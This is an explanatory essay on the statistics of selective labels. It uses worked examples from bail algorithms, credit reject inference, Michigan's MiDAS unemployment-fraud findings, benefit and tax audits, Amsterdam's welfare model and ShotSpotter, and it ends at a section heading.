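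Ignorability fails when judges react to something that affects risk and isn't in the data. For example, 100 defendants might have the same age, charge and criminal record, but half come to the hearing with relatives and half come alone. The judge sees this, but the court's database doesn't record it.

| | With relatives | Alone | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Released | 40 | 20 | 60 |
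| Failed after release | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Jailed | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Would have failed if released | 1 | 15 | 16 |

An analyst who has only the database sees that 14 of the 60 released defendants failed, or 23%, and assumes that the 40 jailed defendants would have failed at the same rate. The analyst concludes that 23% of the detentions were right, when the true figure is 40%. The same assumption will make an algorithm under test look too good. If it recommends releasing all 40, the analyst expects about nine more failures, but there would be 16. The analyst can't detect the mistake from the records, because they would look the same if relatives made no difference and the judge had chosen whom to jail at random.

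Jung, Shroff and colleagues (2018) warn that when ignorability fails, an algorithm's actual effects can differ from its predicted ones. They suggest assuming a hidden factor of a given strength and recalculating. If the analyst in the example allows the jailed defendants' odds of failing to be up to twice those of similar released defendants, the precision of "detain" could be anywhere from 23% to 38%. The true odds were 2.2 times as high, so the true precision falls outside even this wider range. The data can't show how strong a hidden factor the analyst should allow for.

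### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* compares an algorithm with judges without imputing missing outcomes. It relies on differences in how often judges release defendants. Many courts give each case to whichever judge is on duty, so judges see similar defendants, but some release far more of them than others. Lenient judges therefore release people like those whom strict judges jail, and the two groups are alike even in ways that nobody recorded.

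Suppose lenient judge A releases 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 18 fail, while strict judge B releases 70, of whom 12 fail. To compare an algorithm with judge B, an analyst starts with the 90 defendants A released, since the court knows what all of them did. The algorithm, trained on other cases, ranks them by risk. The analyst removes the 20 riskiest, as if the court had jailed them, leaving 70 released, as many as B released. If 11 of those 20 had failed, seven failures remain, compared with B's 12. The method is called contraction because it shrinks the lenient judge's released group.

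Contraction also gives the precision of some detentions. Of the 20 people the algorithm would add to A's jail list, 11 had failed, so 55% of these extra flags were correct. Judge B also jails 20 more people per 100 than A, but prevents only six more failures, or 30% of the extra detentions. This 30% is a net figure if B releases some of the people A would jail. The ten defendants A jailed have no outcomes, so the precision of jailing all 30 people could be between 37% and 70%, depending on how many of those ten would have failed.

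Contraction works only if the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random. If it sent its hardest cases to B, the algorithm would look better than it is. The judges must also differ in leniency, and the lenient one must have heard enough cases to make the count reliable. The method can't estimate what would happen at a release rate above 90%, because the analyst can only remove people from A's released group.

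It also doesn't test the algorithm on its own. Judge A had already screened out ten people, perhaps for reasons not recorded in any database, and the algorithm might have released some of them. If it had released four, there could have been up to four more failures, for a total of 11 per 100, still fewer than B's 12. The result would be less certain if judge A had been less lenient and jailed more people.

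### The New York City study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 758,027 bail decisions that New York City judges made between 2008 and 2013. The judges released about 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those missed a court date. State law required judges to consider only that risk, so the main model predicted missed court dates, which the study calls "crime" for short. The model, a long series of small decision trees, used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race.

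The judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The model's precision for the whole group could be anywhere from 27% to 79%, depending on how many of the jailed defendants would have missed court if released.

To apply contraction, Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges who sat in the same courthouse, in the same month and on the same day of the week, and sorted them into fifths by leniency. They then used the model to choose which defendants to jail among those the most lenient judges had released.

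| Compared with the most lenient fifth | Extra defendants jailed | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth of judges | 7 points | 10% |
| Model, same extra jailing | 7 points | 20% |
| Strictest fifth of judges | 22 points | 31% |
| Model, same extra jailing | 22 points | 50% |

To match the judges' falls of 10% and 31%, the model needed to jail only about 3 and 11 points more people.

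The study's best-known figures come from a different calculation, in which the model decides about everyone. Missed court dates would fall by 24.7% at the judges' release rate, or the number of people in jail would fall by 41.9% with no increase in missed dates. The model would have released some people whom the judges jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues estimated those people's outcomes from similar defendants who were released. Both figures therefore depend on ignorability, which the contraction results don't need.

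Kleinberg and colleagues tested that assumption indirectly. If strict judges were good at spotting risks that the database doesn't record, the people they release should fail less often than people with the same predicted risk released by lenient judges. The failure rates were similar, which is good evidence about defendants whom some judges release and others jail, but little evidence about those whom nearly every judge jails. The researchers also kept about 200,000 cases aside for a final test and repeated the simulation on about 150,000 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, where missed court dates fell by 19% at the same release rate.

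### What else judges care about

A judge might jail someone who would certainly come to court but might attack a witness. A study that looks only at missed court dates counts that detention as a mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted-payoff bias. They checked other outcomes and found that every category of crime, including violent crime, would fall under their algorithm's release decisions, and that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities in jailing. These checks cover only what police and court records contain, so they miss other reasons for a judge's decision, such as releasing a riskier defendant who would otherwise lose a job or leave children without care.

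*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar gap at child-protection hotlines. The models predict whether the authorities will take a child into foster care, but call workers want to find any child at risk, including those the authorities can help at home. If a worker sends an investigator to a family that can be helped at home, the decision looks like a false alarm in the records. The visit may also reduce the risk that prompted it.

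The economist Ashesh Rambachan asked whether judges' private knowledge or goals could explain their choices in the same number of New York cases. His test looks for judges who release people from one group even though those people fail more often than the people they jail from another group possibly could. If a judge weighs failures in both groups equally, that pattern is a mistake whatever the judge knew. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes of this kind, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The 20% is a share of judges, so the article is wrong to conclude from it that algorithms would be 20% more accurate. Rambachan cautions that replacing judges would not necessarily be better, because that depends on the justice system's goals.

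### Simulated gains and a real trial

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated their gains by simulation, and no court acted on the model's advice. Judges who see a score may ignore it or follow it only when it matches their own view. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges saw a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment for some arrested people and not for others. Providing the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what the arrested people did next.

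A randomised trial can also compare errors without outcomes for the people in jail. Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, judges release 700, of whom 560 behave and 140 fail. With it, they release 720, of whom 590 behave and 130 fail. Because defendants were assigned at random, both halves contain the same number of people who would behave if released, apart from chance. The second half released 30 more of them, so it jailed 30 fewer. The score therefore prevented 30 wrong detentions and 10 failures. The total number of wrong detentions in either half remains unknown, so precision does too.

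Ben-Michael and colleagues developed methods of this kind and applied them to the Wisconsin trial. They found that showing judges the score did not significantly improve their accuracy, and that following the score alone would have done worse than the judges. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the Wisconsin score is a simple sum of points, much cruder than the New York model. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with clarifying and improving on researchers' earlier rules of thumb for selective labels.

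Evaluating a rule that no court has ever tried requires more assumptions. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data on decisions that judges made with and without the same assessment. It again relies on ignorability, here the assumption that among defendants with the same recorded features, the same score and the same access to the score for the judge, the judge's decision is unrelated to how the defendants would behave. It also assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, which would be false if a judge told a defendant about the score.

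### Estimating the base rate from several judges

Comparing judges who differ in leniency can also help to estimate b, the base rate missing from the formula for precision. In the toy example, judge A released 90 defendants per 100 and saw 18 fail. Between zero and ten of the ten people jailed would have failed if released, so b is between 18% and 28%. If cases reach judges at random, b is the same for judge B, and the precision of B's 30 detentions is between 20% and 53%. A judge who released 98 people per 100 would narrow b to a range of two percentage points.

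Arnold, Dobbie and Hull build on this idea in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, which considers a "supremely lenient" judge who releases nearly everyone. No such judge has to exist if analysts can extend the trend in failure rates across real judges. Judge B's failure rate among people released is 17.1%, and judge A's is 20%. A straight line through these two points reaches 21.4% at a release rate of 100%. With b at 21.4%, the precision of "detain" is 31% for judge B and 48% for the algorithm at B's release rate. Two judges are far too few for a reliable trend. Even with hundreds, the estimate depends on the shape of the curve beyond the most lenient judge, though this matters less the closer that judge's release rate is to 100%.

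Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the judge's identity as an instrumental variable. This is something that affects whether an outcome becomes visible but has no connection to what the outcome would be. Writing Z for the judge, they show that under certain conditions the base rate among people with features x is

b(x) = Cov(D × Y, Z | X = x) / Cov(D, Z | X = x).

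With two judges and no recorded features, this is the difference in failures divided by the difference in releases, or (0.18 − 0.12) / (0.90 − 0.70) = 30%. But b can't be above 28% given judge A's records, so at least one of the conditions must be false here.

The error probably arises because the data violate a condition that Chen and colleagues call "no unmeasured common effect modifiers". It requires that the hidden features that raise a defendant's risk do not tend to make the choice of judge matter more or less. Real courts are unlikely to meet this condition, because nearly every judge releases the safest defendants. The choice of judge therefore matters mainly for borderline defendants, who are riskier than average. The formula gave the risk of this borderline group instead of the risk of all defendants. Chen and colleagues describe the conditions for an exact answer as too strong,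 and they derive upper and lower limits for cases where those conditions fail. Recorded features can tighten the limits, because the most lenient judge may differ from one kind of defendant to another.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes a similar distinction for measures of both accuracy and fairness. Its exact estimates require ignorability and overlap. When a judge sees information that is missing from the database, the paper derives only ranges.

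### Reject inference in lending

Lenders worked on this problem for decades before it had its current name, using methods they call reject inference. The analyst guesses how refused applicants would have repaid and adds the guesses to the data. One version labels a refused applicant as a defaulter if a model's score passes a cutoff. In another, called parcelling, the analyst divides refused applicants into score bands and chooses a default rate for each band, often higher than the rate among approved borrowers with similar scores.

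Extrapolating from approved borrowers adds no information about refused ones. Many scorecards use logistic regression, which predicts a default probability pᵢ for an applicant with features xᵢ. Fitting the model means choosing its weights so that

sum over approved applicants of (yᵢ − pᵢ) × xᵢ = 0,

where yᵢ is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. Now suppose the lender gives every refused applicant the model's own prediction as a label and fits the model again to everyone. Each refused applicant adds a term (label − pᵢ) × xᵢ to the sum. With the old weights, the label and pᵢ are the same number, so every added term is zero and the old weights still solve the equation. The lender gets the same model back with many more rows of data behind it.

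Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, analyzed data on 5,908 existing customers of a German bank. When he assumed ignorability and extended the scorecard to refused applicants, its coefficients didn't change, but their standard errors grew to as much as 1.87 times the original size because the results now described people whose repayment nobody had observed. Three of the nine coefficients that had looked statistically significant no longer did.

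The same circularity can make refusals look well founded. *AI-BAAM* (2025) describes a credit model for small businesses in Malaysia, trained on approved applicants. The model rated 256 of 264 refused applicants high risk, and the paper concludes that the refusals reflected genuine credit risk. But none of the 264 received a loan, so this result shows only that the model and the lender mostly agree. They would also agree if both overestimated the same risk.

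### What happened when a lender approved people at random

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses outcomes that lenders normally lack, because the online lender Monedo had approved 1,967 applicants at random from everyone who applied. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved in the usual way.

These figures give the precision of Monedo's refusals, if the random loans match its ordinary applicants in timing and definitions. The lender had historically approved between 20% and 40% of applicants. The formula gives a precision of (0.66 − 0.39 × 0.20) / 0.80, or 73%, at a 20% approval rate, and 84% at 40%. So most refusals were right, but about one in six to one in four refused applicants would have repaid.

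Kozodoi and colleagues used the random loans to test various corrections. Only four of the training methods they compared did better than ignoring refused applicants. Labelling every refused applicant as bad did worst, lowering the usual ranking score from 0.80 to 0.67. They concluded that reject inference has modest potential for improving a scorecard.

Kozodoi and colleagues had more success evaluating a scoring model. Their method takes each refused applicant's chance of default from an existing score, draws good or bad labels at random according to those chances, and averages the results over many draws. Its estimates of the ranking score were typically off by 0.011, against 0.123 for estimates from approved borrowers alone. The method still imputes the missing labels, so it depends on the existing score being roughly right about refused applicants. They could confirm that only because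 they had the random loans.

### Refusals with no approved counterpart

Some lenders refuse everyone below a fixed credit score. *Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications made in 2012 to Lending Club, an American company that arranged loans between individuals. Of these, 53,367 became loans. None of the 180,903 applicants with scores below 660 got a loan, nor did any of the 23,097 with no standardised score. These two groups make up 60% of all refusals. For them the overlap condition fails completely, and any estimate of their default rate is a guess based on people with better scores.

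A low approval rate is a problem even when it isn't zero. The German bank approved 63.4% of its existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones. When Bücker weighted the approved applicants to represent all applicants, one of them counted as 307 people.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using expert decisions as labels where experts always agree. If every hotline worker would handle a certain kind of call the same way, that decision becomes the label. The method assumes that experts are right when they agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that the data alone can't confirm this, since experts can share a bias. The method can't be used to check a lender's precision, because it would count every unanimous refusal as correct.

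Some statisticians try to measure the effect of hidden information with a shadow variable, a recorded fact that helps to predict default but doesn't influence approval, given the applicant's other features and true outcome. Given those features, any difference in this fact between approved applicants and all applicants must come from the link between approval and default, so statisticians can use it to estimate how strong that link is. Bücker co-wrote a 2013 analysis of the German bank's data that used the number of months at the current address as the shadow variable. From 9,780 applications, of which the bank approved 4,000, the analysis estimated that a good risk's odds of approval were 939 times those of a bad risk.

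Bücker's new analysis found that months at the address barely predicted default. The test statistic was 0.33, well below the usual minimum of 10, so the data were compatible with an odds ratio anywhere from 1.6 to about 630,000. He also proves that lenders should expect this, because the best possible scorecard uses every recorded fact that helps to predict default, and any such fact therefore also influences approval. A useful shadow variable would have to be something the scorecard couldn't use.

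### Approving some marginal applicants

Random approval across the whole range of scores is expensive, as Monedo's 66% default rate shows, so a lender may prefer to approve only a random sample of applicants just below its cutoff. Suppose the cutoff would refuse 10,000 people, 2,000 of them in that band. The lender approves 200 of those 2,000, and 50 default. The default rate in the band is then about 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 31%. This estimate helps the lender decide whether to lower its cutoff slightly, but the outcomes of the other 8,000 remain unknown, so the precision of all the refusals could be anywhere from 5% to 85%. If the lender assumes that people with worse scores default at least as often, the lower limit rises to 25%.

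*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) studies a decision-maker that weighs the losses it accepts in order to learn against later gains. In the simplest case, where everyone looks the same, the best policy is a threshold that becomes stricter as labels accumulate. Approving a risky loan is more useful early on because its outcome can improve more later decisions.

Lenders that use a single automated scorecard can't rely on disagreement between decision-makers, because the same rule handles every application. They can instead compare applicants from before and after a past change in the cutoff, provided that the two groups were alike. Courts could also lose the disagreement between judges if all judges began to follow the same score.

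### Models that change the people they score

Applicants may change over time, because a scorecard can affect who applies and what they put on the form. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* also shows what can happen when a lender keeps retraining on the loans its last model approved. In its simplest example, the current model refuses a group containing 90% of applicants and approves a group containing the other 10%, and all of them would repay. A lender with full data would end up scoring the two groups the same. With only the approved loans, retraining widens the gap between the groups' scores as far as the model's settings allow, even though no applicant changes their behaviour.

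*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* proposes using the real outcomes of approved borrowers and a near-worst-case estimate for each refused applicant. The lender must first set upper and lower limits on each refused applicant's chance of repaying. Earlier approvals can narrow those limits if the lender also assumes a maximum amount by which that chance can change from one model to the next. In simulated lending, the method's results were close to those of retraining with every label. The method keeps a model from drifting too far, but the limits still depend on the lender's assumptions.

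Benefit offices have an easier task because, after they stop a payment, an investigator can often still check whether the past claim was valid.

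## Benefit and tax fraud: random audits and the review of past decisions

Investigators can check an accusation of benefit fraud years later, because the claim forms, wage reports and letters stay on file and the claimant can usually still answer questions. These checks cost money, but an agency that never does them has little idea how often its fraud flags are wrong. Michigan's unemployment agency paid for such checks only after a computer program had accused tens of thousands of people.

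### How MiDAS reached a finding

The agency began using the program, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System or MiDAS, in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, describes how it worked. MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. When the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen online contact and 14 if they used paper. If no answer came, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency.

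Some of the multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional. Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS had no way to assess it. The system usually issued its findings at night, then sent a demand for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, it could intercept tax refunds, and after that the agency garnished wages.

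Many mismatches arose because employers often reported wages by the quarter and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging gives her $500 in every week, so she appears to have hidden $4,000 of earnings while claiming.

### What the reviews found

The agency stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015 and then reviewed old ones with the US Department of Labor. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases, and the reviewers checked 22,427 of them. They found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. News reports usually give this percentage. Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) credits it to the state's Auditor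 General, whose audit instead examined the results of appeals.

The agency then reviewed the remaining findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results, from which the precision can be calculated.

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
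| Computer only | 40,195 | 85% | 15% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 56% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | 70% | 30% |

The 93% rate was correct for the first batch but too high for all the findings. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* applies it to more than 60,000 findings, which would make about 58,000 of them false, but the final review reversed about 44,000.

The first batch was large but not random. If all 22,427 cases belong to the computer-only group, the agency must have reversed about 74% of the others in that group. Treating the batch as a random sample would have given a 95% confidence interval of 93.2% to 93.8%, which is well above the final 85%.

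The gap between 85% and 44% is weak evidence that involving a person helped. The court noted that staff who made findings used the same decision rules as the computer. MiDAS also referred cases to investigators, and those cases may have been stronger or weaker to begin with. The grouping of cases changed too. In May 2017 the agency put the number with staff involvement at about 28,000, and three months later it was 22,589.

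### What counted as a wrong finding

A reversal didn't always mean that the claimant was innocent. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that reviewers confirmed 7,582 of the first 14,454 reviewed cases with staff involvement and reversed the other 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding rested on averaging wages, which the Department of Labor had since disallowed. Reviewers reversed these cases unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages, and many employers were hard to persuade.

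Some of those claimants may have committed fraud that nobody could prove. Assuming the confirmed findings were right, precision in this batch was 52% if none of them did and 87% if all of them did. The law rightly gives claimants the benefit of the doubt before the state takes their money, but an analyst can only say that the program's precision was somewhere in that range.

The definition of a positive matters just as much. In most of the cases reversed in the full review, the claimant had been overpaid but hadn't meant to deceive anyone. MiDAS was therefore much more precise at detecting overpayments than at detecting fraud, but the agency charged people the penalty for fraud.

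### Why few people appealed

The precision of the findings was about 30%. Only 4,955 had been appealed and resolved, and nobody had appealed another 62,784. A manager who assumed that people appeal when they are wrongly accused, and who counted every one of those appeals as an error, would have estimated precision at 93%.

Those who did appeal usually won or had their cases sent back. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016), the Auditor General found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them. Treating the other 92% as errors would overstate the error rate, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal, and some of those cases were dismissed or returned to the agency without a decision on fraud. Online platforms face the same difficulty when they use appeals against deleted posts to measure error.

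Many of the accused didn't know about the accusation. In the Michigan Supreme Court case *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), claimant Teddy Broe said the agency had sent its notices to an online account he had stopped using because he no longer received benefits. The agency took his tax refunds in May 2015 and withdrew the finding that November. Kristen Mendyk, a plaintiff in the federal case, had moved, and the agency sent the papers to her old address. It collected $5,983.71 from her. She admitted misreporting her wages but said it was a mistake.

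The forms made things worse. The new questionnaire didn't give claimants the facts behind the suspicion or warn them that not replying would count as fraud. Two different notices had the same title and form number, and neither mentioned that claimants could appeal late if they had a good reason.

Appealing on time did not always stop the collection either. Grant Bauserman used the agency's website to protest a demand for $19,910, but the agency took his tax refund anyway. It later concluded that he had been eligible and returned the money.

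Meanwhile, the numbers that managers could see looked good. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the fund that received the penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. False accusations add to such a fund just as true ones do. According to a later opinion by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in the *Cahoo* case, two officials looked into a complaint that the agency treated every overpayment as fraud and did not find this to be true. The agency's director eventually had the automatic findings switched off because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often.

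### What a refund could not repair

By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, but other harms were harder to undo. Patti Jo Cahoo, whose $7,095 in benefits had become a debt of $34,475, filed for bankruptcy in September 2016, and the agency reversed her finding about four months later. She may have been partly at fault for missing the accusation, since she admitted deleting the agency's emails, but whether a finding is correct should not depend on whether someone reads their email. Kohl reports that many claimants went bankrupt and several lost their homes.

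State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) covered people whose pay, tax refunds or other assets the state's unemployment agency had wrongly seized. A court approved the $20 million settlement in January 2024, for about 3,000 people, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). They had waited nearly nine years. Kohl adds that the agency still treats some unappealed findings as final and collects on them.

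### Auditing a random sample every week

Michigan's review was a one-off that began after the damage was done. The US unemployment system also has a standing audit, Benefit Accuracy Measurement, which requires every state to check a random sample of its payments and denials each week. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description* explains the design. Investigators reconstruct each case from scratch, contacting the claimant, employers and others. Each year they check 360 payments in each of the ten states with the smallest workloads and 480 in each of the rest. They also check 150 denials of each of three kinds: those for too little past work or pay, for the way the job ended, and for other reasons such as not looking for work.

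A denial is a flag, so the share of denials that investigators judge improper is one minus the precision. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) gives the results for denials over past work or pay in 2023. The intervals here are approximate because they ignore the audit's weights.

| | Denials checked | Improper | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,469 | 11.3% | 10.6–12.0% |
| California | 134 | 25.6% | 19–34% |
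| Georgia | 146 | 34.8% | 28–43% |

About 140 cases are enough to show that both states did much worse than the country as a whole, but too few to rank them against each other.

Random sampling can also show which kinds of decisions are most often wrong. Among denials where the state had recalculated the claimant's wages without looking at an alternative, usually more recent, period of work, 56% were improper, compared with 6% where it hadn't recalculated them. O'Rourke suggests that the recalculated cases were harder, for instance because an employer had wrongly treated the worker as a contractor and reported no wages.

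The audit distinguishes denials with the wrong outcome from denials that were badly made. In California, 97% of these denials contained an error, but in most of them the claimant was ineligible anyway. The audit also counts a denial as improper if the claimant was entitled to benefits but missed the deadline to appeal. Michigan instead treated unappealed findings as correct, which is one reason its own records made MiDAS look accurate.

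Denied claimants are harder to reach than paid ones. In the 2024 results, investigators did not interview the claimant in 19% of paid cases and 41% to 56% of denied cases, depending on the type of denial. Investigators also check only the reason that the state gave for the denial. A claimant whom the state rejected for quitting a job may have been eligible on that point but ineligible on another.

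The sample has no separate category for fraud findings. If Michigan had added one and checked 150 of MiDAS's unappealed findings at random, and reviewers had reversed 70% of them, as they did in the full review, the interval would have run from 62% to 77%. That estimate would have described the whole system much better than the first review did with 22,427 cases, and the agency could have had it within months of launching MiDAS.

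### Using the unflagged cases to estimate recall

The audit samples from all payments, whether or not anyone suspected them, so it gives an estimate of total overpayments, including those the state's fraud controls miss. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Detection of Overpayments* measure divides the amount a state has formally identified for recovery by the audit's estimate of the amount the state could have detected and recovered. This ratio is a kind of recall, measured in dollars.

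U.S. Department of Labor figures for 2001 give about $670 million in unemployment insurance overpayments identified out of $1.14 billion detectable, a recall of 59%. Recall depends heavily on the denominator. The department's *Detectable and Recoverable UI Overpayments in FY 2001* uses a broader total of $1.8 billion, which includes overpayments that are hard to detect with ordinary methods, and puts the share that states identified at about one third.

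The department's *Core Measures Glossary* gives 50% to 95% as the expected range for each state's score. But the numerator is the money a state has claimed back, rightly or wrongly, so a state could raise its score by accusing innocent people. MiDAS's false findings would have raised Michigan's score until the agency reversed them. Estimating recall accurately first requires auditing the flags and removing the false ones from the numerator.

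The audits continue. In December 2025 the U.S. Department of Labor issued *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025), with instructions for completing that year's samples of paid and denied claims.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions investigates a random sample of benefit claims each year to estimate how much it overpays. It has also used a risk model to choose Housing Benefit claims for local councils to review. In June 2024 the *Guardian* reported figures, obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, showing that about two thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate, so the model's precision was about one third.

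On its own, one third says little about the model. A random sample of the same kind of claim gives the base rate, and then

recall = (share of claims flagged × precision) / base rate.

Suppose the model flags 5% of claims, a third of the flagged claims are wrong, and the random sample finds that 10% of all claims are wrong. The model is more than three times as good as picking claims at random, yet it catches only about 17% of the wrong ones. If the random sample had found 30% of claims wrong, the model would be barely better than random selection. The calculation works only if the investigators checking the flagged claims and those checking the random sample use the same definition of a wrong claim and look equally hard.

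### Auditors also miss things

Everything so far treats the investigator's verdict as the truth, but investigators also miss fraud. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Reducing UI Payment Errors* reports that the random audit underestimates unreported earnings, typically from people who have gone back to work but keep claiming. If the job pays cash, the claimant's file has no record of it.

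The problem is larger in tax. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has audited random samples of tax returns for decades, partly to estimate how much tax people evade. In the 1970s it compared its examiners' findings with reports from banks and employers that the examiners hadn't seen. It concluded that for every dollar of hidden income examiners found without such reports, they missed another $2.28. It therefore multiplied these findings by 3.28, which implies that the examiners had found about 30% of the hidden income.

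A multiplier of this kind can't correct for evasion that no examiner would recognise. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2021) compares random audits with other enforcement data and finds that the audits miss most evasion through offshore accounts and through businesses that pass their profits on to their owners. It estimates that the richest 1% hide more than 20% of their true income, and that about six percentage points of this is sophisticated evasion that random audits don't detect. An audit that misses evasion makes recall look too high and precision look too low, because some of the flags it clears were right.

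### Detection-controlled estimation

The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a way around 1990 to estimate what examiners miss by comparing the examiners. It resembles the comparison of strict and lenient judges, except that here the officials differ in how much they find. Let e be the share of returns that hide income and d the chance that a given examiner finds it when it is there. Assuming that examiners never see evasion where there is none,

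share of audits that find evasion = e × d.

An audit that finds nothing may mean an honest return or missed cheating. The records don't show which, but differences between examiners give a clue. Suppose the IRS randomly assigns similar returns to three examiners, who each audit 100. Anna finds hidden income in 40, Ben in 30 and Carla in 20. Because the returns are alike, Ben and Carla must have missed some cases that Anna would have caught. If Anna catches everything, the evasion rate e is 40%, Ben's detection rate is 75% and Carla's is 50%. Together they found 90 of 120 cases, so the IRS should multiply their count by 1.33 to estimate the true total.

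The estimate depends on how much of the hidden income Anna catches. If she catches only 80%, e is 50%, the true total is 150 cases and the multiplier is 1.67. The audit results would be the same either way. Comparing examiners shows only how good they are relative to one another, so someone still has to decide how good the best one is.

Feinstein's full method estimates two equations together, one for the chance that a return with certain features understates income and one for the chance that a particular examiner detects it. It can produce an absolute figure because it assumes a mathematical form for both. It also needs a variable that affects detection but not evasion, such as the examiner's experience. Like the comparison of judges, it gives wrong estimates if the tax office assigns its most suspicious returns to particular examiners.

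A second audit of the same returns would let the analyst estimate how many cheats the first one missed. Suppose Anna and Ben examine the same 100 returns without consulting each other. Anna finds 40 cheats, Ben finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. Anna has caught 24 of Ben's 30, or 80%, so her 40 should be about 80% of all the cheats, which puts the total at 50. This works only if a cheat who fools one examiner is no more likely than any other cheat to fool the second. Both examiners would probably miss a well-hidden offshore account, and the true total would then be above 50.

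### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam tested a fraud model called Smart Check on live cases before relying on it. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of the project in June 2025. The city built the model to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look, and wanted it to be more accurate and fairer than caseworkers. The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch nationals. The developers reduced this gap by reweighting the training data.

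In 2023 the city ran the model on real applications and compared its choices with those of its caseworkers. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and Dutch applicants and women were now more likely to be wrongly flagged. The model also selected more people for investigation than the caseworkers did, without being better at finding problem applications, and the city dropped it.

The caseworkers were the right comparison because they would otherwise have done the job. Old cases would have been a poor test because they covered only people whom someone already suspected. Investigating everyone flagged by the model or a caseworker shows which has higher precision and which finds more, but it leaves recall unknown, as does any check of flagged cases alone.

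Amsterdam's investigators could ask an applicant for bank statements, but police officers who respond to an automatic gunshot alert often find nobody there and nothing on the ground.

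## Gunshot detection: alerts that mostly cannot be confirmed

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that more than 150 American cities have used to send police to suspected gunfire, including gunfire that nobody reports. Its maker, also called ShotSpotter until April 2023, is now SoundThinking. When several microphones pick up a loud, sudden noise, software locates the source by comparing when and at what angle the sound reached each one, and checks whether the noise resembles a gunshot. An employee at a review centre then listens to the recording, looks at the shape of the sound wave, and either publishes an alert or dismisses the noise. The company intends this to take less than a minute. In New York in June 2023, police received an alert 43 seconds after the noise on average, and officers arrived just under four minutes later, according to the NYC Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on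 the New York City Police Department's Oversight*.

Reviewers strongly influence what counts as a gunshot. Over eleven months of 2021, the software marked 691,392 sounds in Chicago as gunfire, and reviewers rejected 648,332 of them, or 94%. These figures come from *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023) by Brendan Max, a lawyer who heads the forensic science division of the Cook County public defender's office. The Associated Press obtained a confidential company document that gives reviewers broad discretion to overrule the software. The flagged cases are therefore the alerts that reviewers publish, not the sounds that the software marks.

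Officers who answer an alert look for shell casings, bullet holes, victims and witnesses. A fresh casing suggests that the alert was right, while teenagers with firecrackers suggest that it was wrong. Usually the officers find neither, because a gunman who fired twice and drove off may leave no more trace than a truck that backfired. They then record the alert as unconfirmed. Checking it later is harder than reopening an old benefits claim file, because someone may have picked up the casings.

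### The rival figures

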